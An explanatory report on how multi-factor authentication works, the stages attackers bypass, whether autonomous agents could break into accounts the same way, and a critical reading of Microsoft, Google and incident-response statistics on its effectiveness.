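# Multi-factor authentication as a barrier to automated account intrusion

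## How a sign-in works and where the second factor fits

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires two or more different kinds of proof to sign in, such as a password and a registered phone. Companies and online services use it because passwords leak. People reuse them, pick easy ones and type them into fake websites. With MFA, a stolen password alone should not open the account. Attackers still get past it in several ways, most of which developed around human attackers who could, for example, talk to a help desk or wait for a victim to approve a sign-in on their phone.

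An autonomous agent is an AI model that uses tools and chooses its own actions towards a goal, without a person directing each step. Whether such an agent could break into accounts by the same routes depends on what each route requires. Understanding those requirements requires knowing how a sign-in normally works.

Much of the vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes sign-in rules for federal agencies that others may also adopt. NIST finished the current edition of its digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4, in July 2025, after almost four years of work and nearly 6,000 public comments.

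NIST's *Glossary* lists three kinds of factor: something you know (a password or PIN), something you have (a phone or a hardware security key) and something you are (a fingerprint or a face). MFA requires factors of different kinds, so a password plus the name of a first pet doesn't qualify, because both are things you know. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* allows fingerprints and faces only in combination with a physical device, and recommends checking them on the user's own device. So when someone signs in over the internet with a password, the second factor is in practice something they have, often their phone.

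The authentication volume of *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton et al., 2025) sets three levels of assurance. Level 1 accepts a single factor. Level 2 requires two distinct factors, and the service must also offer a phishing-resistant option, meaning one whose proof nobody can relay from a false site to the real one. Level 3 requires a phishing-resistant method and a cryptographic key that cannot leave its hardware. Because level 2 only requires services to offer the phishing-resistant option, a service can meet the standard while most of its users still use text-message codes.

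### Enrolment and the password

When an employee opens her cloud-hosted work mailbox, her browser first goes to the company's identity provider, such as Microsoft Entra ID or Okta. This service checks her proof of identity and confirms who she is to other applications. Her sign-in has six stages: enrolment of a factor, a password check, a risk assessment, a second-factor challenge, the issue of a session token and the later use of that token.

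An employee enrols once, usually in her first days at the company, by tying a phone or a security key to her account. If she wants to add another factor later, NIST requires her to sign in at the strongest level her account supports, or at the level the new factor will serve if that is lower. The provider must also notify her through a separate channel, so that she hears about any factor she did not add.

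Until a user registers a second factor, only a password protects the account, so an attacker who knows the password can sign in and register a second factor first. Microsoft sells a partial fix. Under its *Common Conditional Access policy*, the provider blocks suspicious sign-ins by users who have not yet registered for MFA.

The provider compares the password the user types with a stored, scrambled copy. NIST asks for at least 15 characters where the password stands alone and 8 where a second factor follows, and it allows at most 100 consecutive failures per account before the provider must disable the password. Two common attacks stay well below that limit. *Brute Force* (2020), an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques, lists credential stuffing, in which attackers try usernames and passwords leaked from one service on unrelated ones, counting on people to reuse passwords.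 MITRE's *Password Spraying* defines the other attack as trying one or a few common passwords on many accounts, so that no single account reaches its lockout limit. Some sprayers also deliberately slow their attempts to stay below alarm thresholds, according to *Brute Force*.

Either way, the program ends up with only a correct password. The next screen requires something that no leaked list contains, such as a code that appears for half a minute on the employee's phone. The program can guess a six-digit code, but the provider disables the factor after 100 failed tries, which leaves the program about a one in ten thousand chance of success. NIST chose the limit with these odds in mind. The limit applies to each account separately, so someone with correct passwords for ten thousand accounts could expect to guess their way into about one of them, but would lock nearly all the others.

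### Every sign-in, or only the suspicious ones

After checking the password and before issuing a challenge, many providers estimate the probability that the sign-in request does not come from the account's owner, which Microsoft calls sign-in risk. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019), a study from New York University and Google, lists evidence used in the estimate, such as the reputation of the network address and the device, the location, the browser's configuration, and signs of automation.

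A company can then require a second factor at every sign-in, whatever the estimated risk, or only when the estimated risk is high enough. Microsoft's *Risk-based access policies*, for instance, let an administrator require MFA when the risk is medium or high. People tend to call both arrangements MFA, but the second is a weaker obstacle, because an attacker who has the password and whose sign-in looks ordinary enough is never asked for a second factor.

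Services choose the looser rule partly to spare users the bother and partly because it covers people who never enrolled anything. According to Doerfler and colleagues, Google picks the strongest challenge that the account's owner could be expected to pass. If the account has a phone attached, the challenge uses the phone. Otherwise, Google falls back on a code sent to a second email address, then on questions such as where the user last signed in, and finally on proof of access to any phone number. An attacker who fails a strong challenge is not offered a weaker one. Several of these fallbacks are not second factors in NIST's sense. A security question, for example, is one more thing the user knows.

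The looser rule also does little to stop an intruder who has already got in once. Doerfler and colleagues mention that after a phisher first got into an account, Google's risk analysis did not challenge that phisher's later sign-ins there. They also report that phishers collect victims' phone numbers and network addresses along with their passwords, hoping to get past challenges.

In a 2023 survey of 208 popular websites, about 42% offered MFA and about 22% used risk-based checks (cited in Büttner and Gruschka, 2024, *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings*).

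### Four ways to answer the challenge

Suppose the provider does ask. The employee will probably answer in one of four ways, and each proves something slightly different.

The text-message code is the oldest common second factor. The provider generates a random code of at least six digits and texts it to the user's phone number. Under NIST's rules, she has ten minutes to enter it, and it works once. Entering the code proves control of the phone number, which a phone company can move to another SIM card. NIST classes authentication over the phone network as "restricted", the only method with that label. A provider that uses it must offer an alternative, warn users of the risk and have a plan for when the method is no longer acceptable.

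An authenticator app needs no message. At enrolment the phone and the provider store the same secret key, K, and from then on each can work out the current code without contacting the other. M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues (2011), in *TOTP*, set out the standard calculation:

T = ⌊(t − T₀) / X⌋

code = Truncate(HMAC-SHA-1(K, T))

Here t is the current time in seconds since the start of 1970, T₀ is the starting point (normally 0) and X is the length of a time step (normally 30 seconds). With these values T counts half-minutes, so it equals 1 when t is 59 and 2 when t is 60. HMAC-SHA-1 mixes the key K and the count T into a string of bits that nobody without the key can predict, and Truncate shortens the string to a number that is easy to type, typically six digits. The provider does the same calculation and checks whether its code matches the one the user typed.

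Because typing takes time, M'Raihi and colleagues recommend that providers accept a code from at most one time step back. A code therefore works for a minute or less, and the provider must refuse it after its first use. M'Raihi and colleagues acknowledge that a third party who obtains an unused code can still use it within that time. The formula includes K and the time, but nothing about who is typing the code or into which website.

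An approval request, or push notification, is a message on the registered phone asking the user to confirm a sign-in. In the simplest version, the user only taps "approve" to sign in. NIST no longer accepts this version because attackers learned to send repeated requests until a user approved one just to make them stop. Under the current rules, the user must transfer a secret between the sign-in page and the phone, for example by typing the digits shown on the page into the phone. Choosing the right number from a short list does not satisfy NIST, since a user who cannot see the sign-in page might guess correctly.

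Finally, a passkey is a cryptographic credential that works only with the website the user created it for. Her device keeps a private key, and the provider keeps the matching public key. At sign-in, the provider sends a fresh random number, and the device signs it after she enters a PIN or scans her fingerprint. That one action covers two factors, so a passkey can replace the password. It also resists relaying, because the key depends on the domain name of the page that is actually open. Some passkeys sync between a user's devices through a cloud account. NIST accepts these at level 2 but not at level 3, which requires the key to stay on the device.

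### What the employee gets for her trouble

Once she has passed, the identity provider confirms her identity to the mail service, which issues a session token. The token is data that gives access to anyone who presents it until it expires or the service revokes it. In a browser, it is usually a cookie. NIST's *Session Management* requires at least 64 bits for the secret, which makes guessing it impractical. It also gives a sensible reason for using tokens, which is that people who must repeatedly prove who they are find workarounds that undo the protection.

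From this point, each time she opens a message, her browser sends the token and the mail service checks it. She does not need her phone as a second factor again until the session times out through age or inactivity. This is true even if her company requires MFA at every sign-in, because reading mail with a valid token is not a sign-in.

A token can also keep working after the user thinks the session has ended. The identity provider and the mail service keep separate sessions, so ending one does not end the other. Applications that act on the user's behalf hold access tokens and the refresh tokens used to obtain new ones, and both may work long after the user has left the application. NIST therefore tells services not to treat an access token alone as a sign that the user is present. Device-bound sessions, a forthcoming remedy, make a copied cookie much less useful because the browser proves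 that it holds a secret without sending it.

### The second entrance

If she loses her phone, she cannot answer the challenge. Account recovery is the procedure for restoring her access, and NIST recognises four general methods. She can present a recovery code that she saved at enrolment, receive a new code at an address or number she registered earlier, have a code sent to a trusted associate, or repeat the original identity check. Providers may add other methods, such as a conversation with a support agent.

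After recovering an account, the user can register new factors, and so can anyone who has successfully impersonated her. Büttner and Gruschka model MFA as an "and" and recovery as an "or", and score the security of each method as low, medium or high. Methods joined by "and" take the highest score among them, because an attacker must defeat them all, while methods joined by "or" take the lowest, because defeating one is enough. A password (low) and a hardware key (high) together score high, but adding recovery through an email address (low) reduces the whole account's score to low.

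This is a worst case, because Büttner and Gruschka rate every recovery mailbox as low, having been unable to inspect the mailboxes, and their model leaves out risk checks. Google, for example, blocks recovery attempts from devices and networks that it considers high-risk. But NIST reaches much the same conclusion without a model, calling the replacement of lost factors the weak point in many authentication systems. It attributes this partly to the expense of call centres, which leads organisations to settle for cheaper and often less secure backups.

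### Scripts, operators and agents

An "automated" attack can mean at least three things here. One is a fixed script, which follows steps its author wrote in advance. The usual example is a credential-stuffing program, which submits a username and password, records whether the password worked and moves on to the next pair. The script cannot get past a challenge its author did not plan for. Doerfler and colleagues caution that some of the bots in their data may only have been testing passwords, so their figures probably understate what bots could do against a challenge if they were programmed to try.

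Some attacks are only partly automated. Software handles the volume, and a person steps in where judgement is needed, perhaps to telephone the victim or try the recovery page. Much phishing works this way, and measurements that separate "bots" from "phishers" partly reflect whether a person was there to step in.

An autonomous agent can choose its next step without a person's help. When it meets a challenge, it can read the page, work out what is required and try something else, such as the recovery link or a token in a file it can already reach. But being adaptable doesn't give it the employee's phone. A second factor tests possession, not whether the visitor is human, as a CAPTCHA does. An agent's advantage over a script is therefore that it can find ways around the challenge, and these differ from stage to stage. Software that signs in with a machine credential, such as a key or certificate,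 isn't asked for a second factor.

| Stage | Bypass that attacks it |
|---|---|
| Enrolment of a factor | Registering the attacker's own phone or key on the account |
| Password check | Credential stuffing, password spraying, phishing |
| Risk assessment | Making the sign-in resemble the owner's usual ones |
| Second-factor challenge | Push fatigue (repeated approval requests), SIM swap (moving the victim's number to the attacker's SIM card), relaying a code through a false site |
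| Issue of a session token | Adversary-in-the-middle phishing (a relaying site keeps the token), device-code phishing (the victim authorises the attacker's device on the genuine page) |
| Later use of the token | Stealing the token from a device and presenting it elsewhere |
| Account recovery | Deceiving a help desk, or taking over the recovery address or number |

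## How much MFA reduces account compromise

Two large studies have measured how often a second factor keeps intruders out. Doerfler and colleagues studied Google accounts in 2018, and Microsoft researchers studied work accounts in 2022. Both teams used a company's private records of attacks on its own sign-in system, which outsiders can't easily check. Both found that MFA stops most attacks, but the exact share is harder to say because people cite figures of 99% and above for several different claims.

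### Microsoft's estimate for work accounts

An identity provider does not know how many of its accounts intruders have entered. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) give three reasons in *How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?*: a user who notices an intruder may change the password without telling anyone, an administrator who hears about it may not tell Microsoft, and Microsoft has billions of accounts, too many to check by hand. The researchers therefore estimated the total from a partial count.

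The researchers began with active users of Azure Active Directory, which Microsoft now calls Entra ID, whose accounts had shown suspicious activity between 22 April and 22 September 2022. Specialists read the logs for a sample of the sessions and decided whether an intruder had got in. They found 1,525 compromised accounts with MFA and 15,195 without.

To get from these counts to the whole population, Meyer and colleagues used the benchmark-multiplier method. Epidemiologists use it to count things that people under-report, such as drug use. Suppose a city's clinics treated 100 drug users last year, and a survey suggests that one drug user in twenty went to a clinic. The city then has about 2,000 drug users. In general,

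N = B / π

where B is the number of cases in the partial count (the benchmark), π is the share of all cases that the benchmark caught, and N is the estimated total.

Meyer and colleagues estimate that π, the share of compromises that the specialists found, is between 2.20% and 3.01% for accounts with MFA. Each compromise found represents about 39, which gives an estimated total, N, of 59,414. For accounts without MFA, π is between 0.18% and 0.26%, each compromise found represents about 466, and N is 7,085,925. These totals are medians from 1,000 simulations, with a small correction because random error in π raises N on average.

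As a share of all accounts in each group, the estimates come to 0.0079% with MFA and 1.0071% without. Over the five months, then, intruders entered about one account in 12,700 with MFA and one in 99 without. Meyer and colleagues calculate the benefit as medical researchers do for vaccines:

risk reduction = 1 − 0.0079% / 1.0071% = 99.22%

They also report that more than 99.99% of accounts with MFA stayed secure, compared with almost 99% of accounts without it. Most accounts aren't compromised in any given five months, so the evidence for MFA is the difference between the two groups.

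Random error in π has little effect on the 99.22% figure, since pairing the extremes of the two ranges moves the risk reduction only between about 98.9% and 99.4%. A bigger worry is how Meyer and colleagues measured π. The formula requires the share of all compromised accounts that the specialists caught, which can't be known without some information about the compromises they missed. Meyer and colleagues write that they drew a random sample of accounts from each group and calculated the proportion that were both compromised and in the benchmark. They don't give the sample size or explain how they recognised compromises that the specialists had not reviewed.

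This matters because the 99.22% figure depends heavily on π. The specialists found about ten times as many compromises without MFA as with it, in groups of roughly equal size. If they had caught the same share of compromises in both groups, the risk reduction would be about 91%. The higher figure relies on the estimate that they caught a share twelve times as large in the MFA group. That estimate may well be right, but a reader who distrusts it can use 91%, which is still a large effect.

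### How many accounts had MFA?

Meyer and colleagues do not publish the number of accounts in each group, but their results imply it. Dividing the estimated compromises by the compromise rates gives

59,414 / 0.000079 ≈ 752 million accounts with MFA

7,085,925 / 0.010071 ≈ 704 million accounts without MFA

So about 52% of the accounts had MFA in 2022. That is surprisingly high, since only 41% of Microsoft's enterprise customers were using MFA two years later, according to ITPro's *Microsoft logs 600 million identity attacks per day*, an article on Microsoft's 2024 security report.

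The total is also odd. Meyer and colleagues say that work accounts made up about a third of all accounts in use in a given month. If there were 1.46 billion work accounts, Microsoft would have had more than four billion accounts in monthly use, or more than one for every two people alive. Perhaps the implied totals include unused accounts. The 41% may also be a share of organisations rather than of accounts, in which case the two adoption figures don't conflict.

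The mismatch has little effect on the main result. With the estimated compromises and the total number of accounts held fixed, the risk reduction would be 98.8% if only 41% of accounts had MFA and 96.6% if only a fifth did.

### When the attacker already has the password

The population estimate includes both accounts under attack and accounts that nobody tried to enter. To examine more closely what the second factor adds, Meyer and colleagues studied 128,000 accounts whose passwords leaked between April and September 2022. In the 30 days before each leak was discovered, attackers had demonstrably tried the leaked password on 7,861 accounts that had MFA. MFA kept them out of 98.56% of those accounts.

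MFA therefore failed on 1.44% of accounts, or about 113. This is about 180 times the compromise rate for accounts with MFA in general, which is expected because every attacker here had already got past the password. The 1.44% figure is more useful for someone whose password has just leaked.

In their abstract, Meyer and colleagues call the 98.56% a reduction in risk. It is the share of attacked accounts on which MFA kept the attacker out, since the sample has no comparison group without MFA. That share equals the reduction in risk only if the password alone would have been enough to get into every account, and Microsoft's other checks would presumably have stopped some of the attackers.

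The failure rate was 0.97% for approval requests in Microsoft's Authenticator app, 0.99% for one-time codes from the same app and 1.66% for codes sent by text message. The app's failure rate was 40.8% lower than that of text messages. Meyer and colleagues describe text messages as 40.8% less effective, which is easy to misread because text messages still stopped about 98.3% of the attacks, compared with about 99.0% for the app.

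The comparison is also based on small numbers. The overall failure rate is so close to the rate for text messages that about two-thirds of the accounts must have used text messages. That leaves roughly 25 failures among accounts that used the app. The app is probably better, but 25 failures are too few to say precisely by how much.

### Google's results by type of attacker

Meyer and colleagues averaged across all the attackers in their data. Doerfler and colleagues separated attackers by type, using Google sign-ins from February to May 2018. Their data contain 300,000 challenges served to automated bots, 50,867 to phishers and 453 to targeted attackers.

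The researchers identified the bots with reCAPTCHA, Google's system for recognising automation. To identify the phishers, they looked for groups of sign-ins that seemed to come from the same attacker among 400,000 accounts whose working passwords phishers had stolen. Only about a fifth of these accounts had any new sign-in activity, so many stolen passwords went unused, at least on Google. The targeted attacks involved 214 accounts that Google already knew to be victims. The researchers checked 100 of the bot sessions and 100 of the phishing sessions by hand, and all were hijacking attempts.

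For each kind of challenge they calculated

prevention rate = 1 − challenges passed / challenges served

| Challenge | Bots | Phishers | Targeted attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval request on a registered phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| One-time code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| One-time code from an authenticator app | 100% | 94% | too few cases |
| Hardware security key | 100% | 100% | too few cases |
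| One-time code to a second email address | 100% | 92% | too few cases |
| Naming the recovery email address | 73% | 68% | 79% |
| Naming the registered phone number | 100% | 26% | 50% |
| Naming the last sign-in location | 100% | 10% | too few cases |

Some of these figures are much more certain than others. The 94% for authenticator codes has a margin of error of seven percentage points, so it does not show that they are worse than text messages. The 100% for security keys against phishers has a margin of 28 points, because phishers rarely encountered one. Two targeted attackers also encountered security keys, and both failed.

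The difference between text messages and approval requests is statistically significant for both phishers and targeted attackers. Doerfler and colleagues suggest three reasons for it. A text message contained only a code, while an approval request showed the type and location of the device signing in, so the victim had a chance to notice something was wrong. Codes sent by text could also stay valid for hours or even days at the time. Finally, an attacker could sometimes trick the phone company into handing over the victim's number.

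Questions about what the user knows worked poorly against phishers, who could put the same questions on a fake page. Security questions were an exception and stopped 93% of phishing attempts, mainly because victims could not remember their answers. When phishers submitted an answer, it was wrong 78% of the time.

Meyer and colleagues cite this study as finding that "challenges and MFA" stopped 100% of automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of targeted attacks, but these figures are for text messages alone. Approval requests did better, and several other challenges did far worse.

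#### What "100% of bots" measures

The study's perfect scores against bots may overstate how well MFA stops them. The researchers warn that some bots may only have been testing passwords, so part of the 100% may come from bots that never tried to get in.

Their data give some support to the warning. Phishers skipped text-message challenges 38% of the time to look for another kind, while bots practically never did. Yet bots passed 27% of the challenges that asked for a recovery email address, probably because leaked databases contain so many addresses. So at least some bots did answer challenges when they had the information. The 100% figure applies to bots as programmed in 2018, and the sample excludes bots that reCAPTCHA mistook for people.

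#### From challenges to accounts

A prevention rate per challenge also doesn't measure how well an account is protected. The formula counts a sign-in as prevented whenever the visitor doesn't pass the challenge, even if they skip it or give up, as many legitimate users do. People signing in from an unfamiliar device, mostly the accounts' owners, passed only 38% of approval requests, so the formula would count the other 62% of sign-ins as prevented.

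An attacker may skip one challenge and pass the next, or never face a challenge at all. Doerfler and colleagues therefore also calculated the share of accounts that no hijacker got into, which was over 99.99% for bots and 92% for phishing. The phishing figure is lower than the rates for text messages and approval requests, partly because it includes people who had no phone attached to their account.

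They give no such figure for targeted attacks, where persistence matters most. Attackers who succeeded had met between one and nine challenges, and some who failed had met as many as twelve before giving up. If a text-message code stops an attacker 76% of the time, and the attacker tries three times, the chance of getting in at least once is

1 − 0.76³ ≈ 56%

This assumes that the attempts are independent, which they surely aren't, since a victim who fell for one trick may fall for the next or may have become suspicious. Still, 76% per challenge is much less reassuring when the attacker tries repeatedly.

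### Reasons to doubt the numbers

Neither study assigned MFA at random. Organisations that turn on MFA probably take other precautions, such as managing employees' devices, which would make MFA look more effective than it is. But administrators may protect their most valuable accounts first, and these attract more determined attackers, which would make MFA look less effective. Nobody can tell from the published data which effect is larger.

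But only a very large bias would overturn the result. Even if accounts without MFA were ten times as exposed to intruders for reasons unrelated to MFA, MFA itself would still reduce the risk by about 92%. This objection also applies less to the leaked-password sample, because every attacker in it had the right password.

The specialists may also have missed some intrusions, because they reviewed only accounts with suspicious activity. An intruder with a stolen session token, for example, may do little that looks unusual. Missing such cases would exaggerate MFA's benefit, because attackers who can't get past the second factor have more reason to steal tokens. If Meyer and colleagues undercounted compromises by a factor of ten in the MFA group but not in the other group, the risk reduction would again be about 92%. Both errors together would reduce it to about 22%, but both would have to be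 very large and bias the result in the same direction.

The data are also old, and this is probably the more serious problem. A protection rate is an average over the attacks that happen to occur, so it can change without any change in MFA. Take the text-message results from Google. If 97% of attacks come from bots and 3% from targeted attackers, the average protection is

0.97 × 100% + 0.03 × 76% ≈ 99.3%

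If the two kinds of attack are equally common, the share blocked drops to 88%. A provider could therefore truthfully report that text-message codes stop 99% of attacks, even if a quarter of the targeted ones get through.

The *Digital Defense Report* (Microsoft, 2025) describes how, as stronger forms of MFA have spread, attackers have turned to stealing tokens and intercepting one-time codes. It also reports that both criminals and state-backed groups have adopted device-code phishing. Much of this change came after 2022.

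Finally, about half of the accounts in the Microsoft study had no MFA, so an attacker who met a second factor could move on to an account without one. If every account had MFA, attackers would have more reason to work on getting past it. So even if MFA reduces the risk to a single account by 99%, giving it to everyone might not eliminate 99% of break-ins. Microsoft already reports that some attacks have shifted from user accounts to the machine credentials of apps and scripts.

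### Three claims that share a number

The 99.22% from Meyer and colleagues compares the risk to accounts with and without MFA. People often confuse it with an older and slightly larger number, which is that 99.9% of compromised accounts did not use MFA. Microsoft presented that number at the RSA security conference in 2020, using data from 2019. Meyer and colleagues repeated the calculation with their own estimates:

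1 − 59,414 / (7,085,925 + 59,414) = 99.17%

The similarity between 99.17% and 99.22% is a coincidence. The share of compromised accounts without MFA depends heavily on how many accounts have MFA. If MFA were useless and only one account in a thousand had it, 99.9% of compromised accounts would lack it.

The dependence is easy to see if the compromise rates stay at 0.0079% and 1.0071% while adoption varies:

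| Accounts with MFA | Share of compromised accounts lacking MFA |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% |
| 52% | 99.2% |
| 90% | 93.4% |
| 99% | 56.3% |

MFA is equally effective in every row, including the last, where nearly half of the compromised accounts have it. That share could be misread as evidence that MFA had stopped working.

The table also shows why Microsoft's figure fell from 99.9% in 2019 to 99.17% in 2022. Meyer and colleagues say that adoption grew by more than 400% between those years, or more than fivefold. If 52% of accounts had MFA in 2022, about 10% or fewer had it in 2019. At 10% adoption, the 2022 compromise rates give 99.9%, so the fall is what one would expect if MFA worked just as well in both years.

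Another claim is that MFA blocks 99% of attacks or attempts. Microsoft uses this claim interchangeably with the one about risk reduction. In its 2025 report, Microsoft says in one place that MFA reduces the risk of identity compromise by more than 99%, which fits the study, and in another that MFA blocks over 99% of unauthorised access attempts. *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), Microsoft's blog post announcing the report, says that MFA blocks over 99% of "identity-based attacks".

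The report also contains a stronger version of the claim, that MFA blocks access in over 99% of cases even when the attacker has a valid username and password. Microsoft's own researchers measured nearly the same thing in the leaked-password sample and got 98.56%. The Authenticator app was the only method to exceed 99%, and it did so by a small margin.

A more basic problem with crediting MFA for 99% of failed attempts is that most attempts fail before they reach it. In Microsoft's analysis of password spraying against 12.2 million accounts, 45% of attempts used a real username with the wrong password, and only 1.5% used the right password and reached MFA.

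Microsoft attributes the 1.5% figure to low adoption of MFA among the targeted accounts, which is probably part of the explanation. But the figure would be low no matter how many accounts used MFA, because an attempt with the wrong password never reaches the second factor. It would help to know how many attempts had the right password and faced no second factor, but Microsoft does not give that number alongside the other two.

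### Attempts and break-ins

Microsoft's 2025 report also contains a chart of identity attacks by type, which the press has read in different ways. The chart uses alerts from two Microsoft security products, Defender XDR and Entra ID Protection, between April and June 2025:

| Type of attack | Share |
|---|---|
| Password spraying or brute force | more than 97% |
| Token theft by malware | 2.4042% |
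| Adversary-in-the-middle phishing | 0.2375% |
| Attacks on identity infrastructure | 0.1692% |
| Attacks on MFA | 0.0033% |
| Consent phishing (tricking a user into granting a malicious app access) | 0.0005% |

Two articles treat a count of alerts as a count of successful intrusions. Help Net Security's *What Microsoft's 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement* cites the 97% right after saying that most breaches begin with stolen or guessed passwords, as though one supported the other. Virtualization Review's *Refining Your Cybersecurity Strategy Based on Data* (2025) correctly calculates a tenfold difference between the next two rows, but concludes from it that attackers bypass MFA ten times as often by stealing tokens with malware as by setting up fake login pages.

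The 0.0033% figure in the row for attacks on MFA understates how often attackers get around MFA, because it leaves out token theft and adversary-in-the-middle phishing. Those two methods also get around MFA, and together they account for about 800 times as many alerts.

Microsoft products raise an alert only when they detect something. Password spraying is easy to detect because it produces huge numbers of failed sign-ins, while a successful relayed login looks much more like an ordinary one. The chart therefore probably understates the methods that are harder to detect, though nobody can say by how much without knowing what the products missed.

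A few prolific attackers can also account for most recorded attacks. Microsoft found that 20 of the more than 50,000 networks that carry sign-in traffic each day are the source of over 80% of malicious password spraying. If the attackers using a few of those networks stopped, every other type of attack would make up a larger share of the total, even if it were no more frequent than before.

Even Microsoft's totals are hard to compare from year to year. ITPro reports that, according to the company's 2024 figures, Microsoft was blocking 7,000 password attacks per second, or about 600 million a day. The 2025 report gives 38 million "identity risk detections" a day, evidently a different unit. In the next edition, covering July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft (2026) puts these detections at about 31 million a day, a fall of 18%. Attackers may have tried less often, or Microsoft may have changed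 what it counts as a risk. On the web page for the 2026 edition, Microsoft (2026) lists phishing-resistant MFA and passkeys among the best safeguards against cyberattacks, but this time gives no percentage.

Even a perfect count of attempts would not reveal how intruders get in, because some methods succeed far more often than others. The share of break-ins due to a method is

(attempts by that method × its success rate) / (all successful attempts)

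Of a million attacks divided as in Microsoft's chart, about 972,000 would be password guesses, 24,000 token thefts and 2,400 adversary-in-the-middle attacks. This example leaves out the three rarest types. Microsoft does not publish success rates, so the rates below are invented. If one guess in 10,000 succeeds, and one in ten of the other attacks, guessing produces about 97 break-ins and the other two methods about 2,640. Guessing then accounts for less than 4% of break-ins despite making up 97% of attempts. If one guess in a hundred succeeds instead, guessing produces 9,720 break-ins, or about 79% of the total.

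Both results are compatible with the chart. To find out which is closer to the truth, someone has to trace actual break-ins back to how the intruder got in.

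## What breach investigations show about MFA

When an organisation discovers a break-in, it often hires incident responders, who read the surviving logs to work out how the intruder got in. Several incident response companies publish statistics on their cases. They could record whether each account the intruder entered had no MFA, had MFA that the organisation did not enforce at that sign-in, or had MFA that the intruder bypassed, but most of the published percentages combine these three situations.

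Cisco Talos' *IR trends Q2 2026* (2026) covers April to June 2026 and gives percentages of cases but not the number of cases. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Google's incident-response business. The percentages in its breakdown by industry imply at least 412 investigations. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) is far larger, with over 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. It pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces and insurers, and counts a breach only if an unauthorised person is confirmed to have obtained data. Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026) covers July to September 2026 and comes from an insurer's response team.

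| Responder | What it counts | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco Talos | "Authentication abuse" | 65% |
| Mandiant | Voice phishing as the first step | 11% |
| Mandiant | Stolen credentials as the first step | 9% |
| Verizon | Credential abuse as the first step | 13% |
| Verizon | Credential abuse at any stage | 39% |
| Beazley Security | Ransomware that began with stolen credentials | 47% |

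None of the six figures directly measures the share of break-ins in which MFA failed. Mandiant's 9% typically covers cases in which the first sign of an intrusion was a login with valid credentials. Some of those accounts presumably had no second factor, and the intruder may have got past one on others. The 11% for voice phishing, in which a live caller manipulates the victim, also includes some MFA failures. One group that Mandiant tracks phoned help desks, posing as employees who needed a password reset or a change to their MFA settings. Voice phishing was the most common first step in cloud break-ins, at 23%, according to Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (2026).

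Another 10% of Mandiant's cases began with access that a different group of intruders had already gained. The second group may never face a sign-in challenge, so its entry is weak evidence of how MFA performed against the first.

The figures also depend on which stage of the attack a responder counts. If an intruder enters through an unpatched server and then uses a stolen administrator password, Verizon includes the case in its 39% but not in its 13%. The 13% is down from 22% a year earlier, partly because Verizon began listing pretexting, in which an attacker deceives someone in a live exchange, as a separate first step. Without that change, the figure would have been 16%.

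### Missing, unenforced or bypassed

The 65% from Cisco Talos comes closest to a measure of MFA failure. Talos does not formally define authentication abuse, but it lists the methods attackers used. These include phishing sites that relay the victim's login to the real site, stolen session tokens, push fatigue, registering the attacker's own device, and old sign-in protocols. The old protocols let attackers bypass the second factor rather than defeat it, because the company left open a way to sign in without one. Talos does not say how much of the 65% each method accounts for.

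The 2024 figures have the same problem. Identity-based attacks made up 60% of that year's cases, according to Cisco Talos' *From the field to the report and back again*. It gives three common reasons why MFA did not stop them: push fatigue, misconfigured policies, and accounts whose owners had never enrolled. Only push fatigue involves getting past a working second factor.

When 99% of a company's accounts have MFA, the few without it can still make up more than half of the compromised accounts. Many organisations are slow to close such gaps. Verizon found that only 23% of outside suppliers had fully fixed missing or poorly secured MFA on their cloud accounts, although half of the individual problems were gone within a month.

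Talos' figure appears to have halved in the third quarter of 2026, though part of the fall may come from a different way of counting. IntelFusions' *Ransomware share of Talos IR cases climbs to 27%* (2026), a news summary of the next Talos report, gives 33% for "missing or weak authentication and MFA". This label describes gaps in victims' defences, while "authentication abuse" describes attackers' actions.

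Missing MFA was part of the problem in the third quarter of 2026. *IR trends Q3 2026* (Johnson, 2026) describes espionage against telecommunications companies that relied on passwords alone, with no evidence of MFA. The intruders also exploited a known software flaw, so it is hard to say how much MFA would have helped.

There is even less evidence on the individual routes attackers use. Cisco Talos' *Phishing and MFA exploitation* reports that "device compromise" rose by 178% in 2025, largely because callers tricked administrators into registering attackers' devices. The report gives no starting number, so the rise could be from 9 cases to 25 or from 900 to 2,500.

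Beazley Security's responders also saw attackers register their own devices and use relaying sites, device-code phishing and stolen session tokens. They judge that three measures would have prevented most of the identity-based attacks they handled that quarter: passkeys, blocking device-code sign-in where nobody needs it, and admitting only devices that the company manages. Their judgement is useful because they knew the details of each case. But it applies to the attacks as they happened, and some of the attackers would surely have tried something else if these measures had stopped them.

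### Shares that move when MFA doesn't

A responder's percentages also depend on what else happened that quarter. Beazley Security reports that stolen credentials fell from 67% of ransomware cases to 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, which sounds like progress on passwords and MFA. But ransomware incidents rose by 38% over the same period. For every 100 incidents in the second quarter, there were 138 in the third, so the number that began with stolen credentials was roughly

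second quarter: 0.67 × 100 = 67

third quarter: 0.47 × 138 ≈ 65

The number of incidents that began this way hardly changed. Their share fell because other ways in became more common, especially exploited software flaws, which rose from about 14 incidents to 39 on the same scale. The calculation assumes that the cases whose origin Beazley Security could determine are typical of the rest.

Cisco Talos' *IR trends Q3 2025* (2025) reports that attacks on internet-facing applications rose from less than 10% of cases to over 60% in one quarter, mostly because of one set of flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software. Attackers bypassed or abused MFA in nearly a third of that quarter's incidents, according to Arabian Business' *Public-facing applications emerge as top cybercrime target, Cisco Talos warns*. That share would presumably have been higher if fewer cases had begun without a sign-in.

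The mix of attacks also changes. Cisco Talos' *IR trends Q4 2025* reports that ransomware fell from 50% of Talos' cases in each of the first two quarters of 2025 to 13% in the last. In a single quarter of 2026, Cisco Talos reports, authentication abuse rose from 35% of cases to 65%. Phishing also rose that quarter, from about a third of cases to over half, so the rise in authentication abuse isn't good evidence that MFA had become half as effective.

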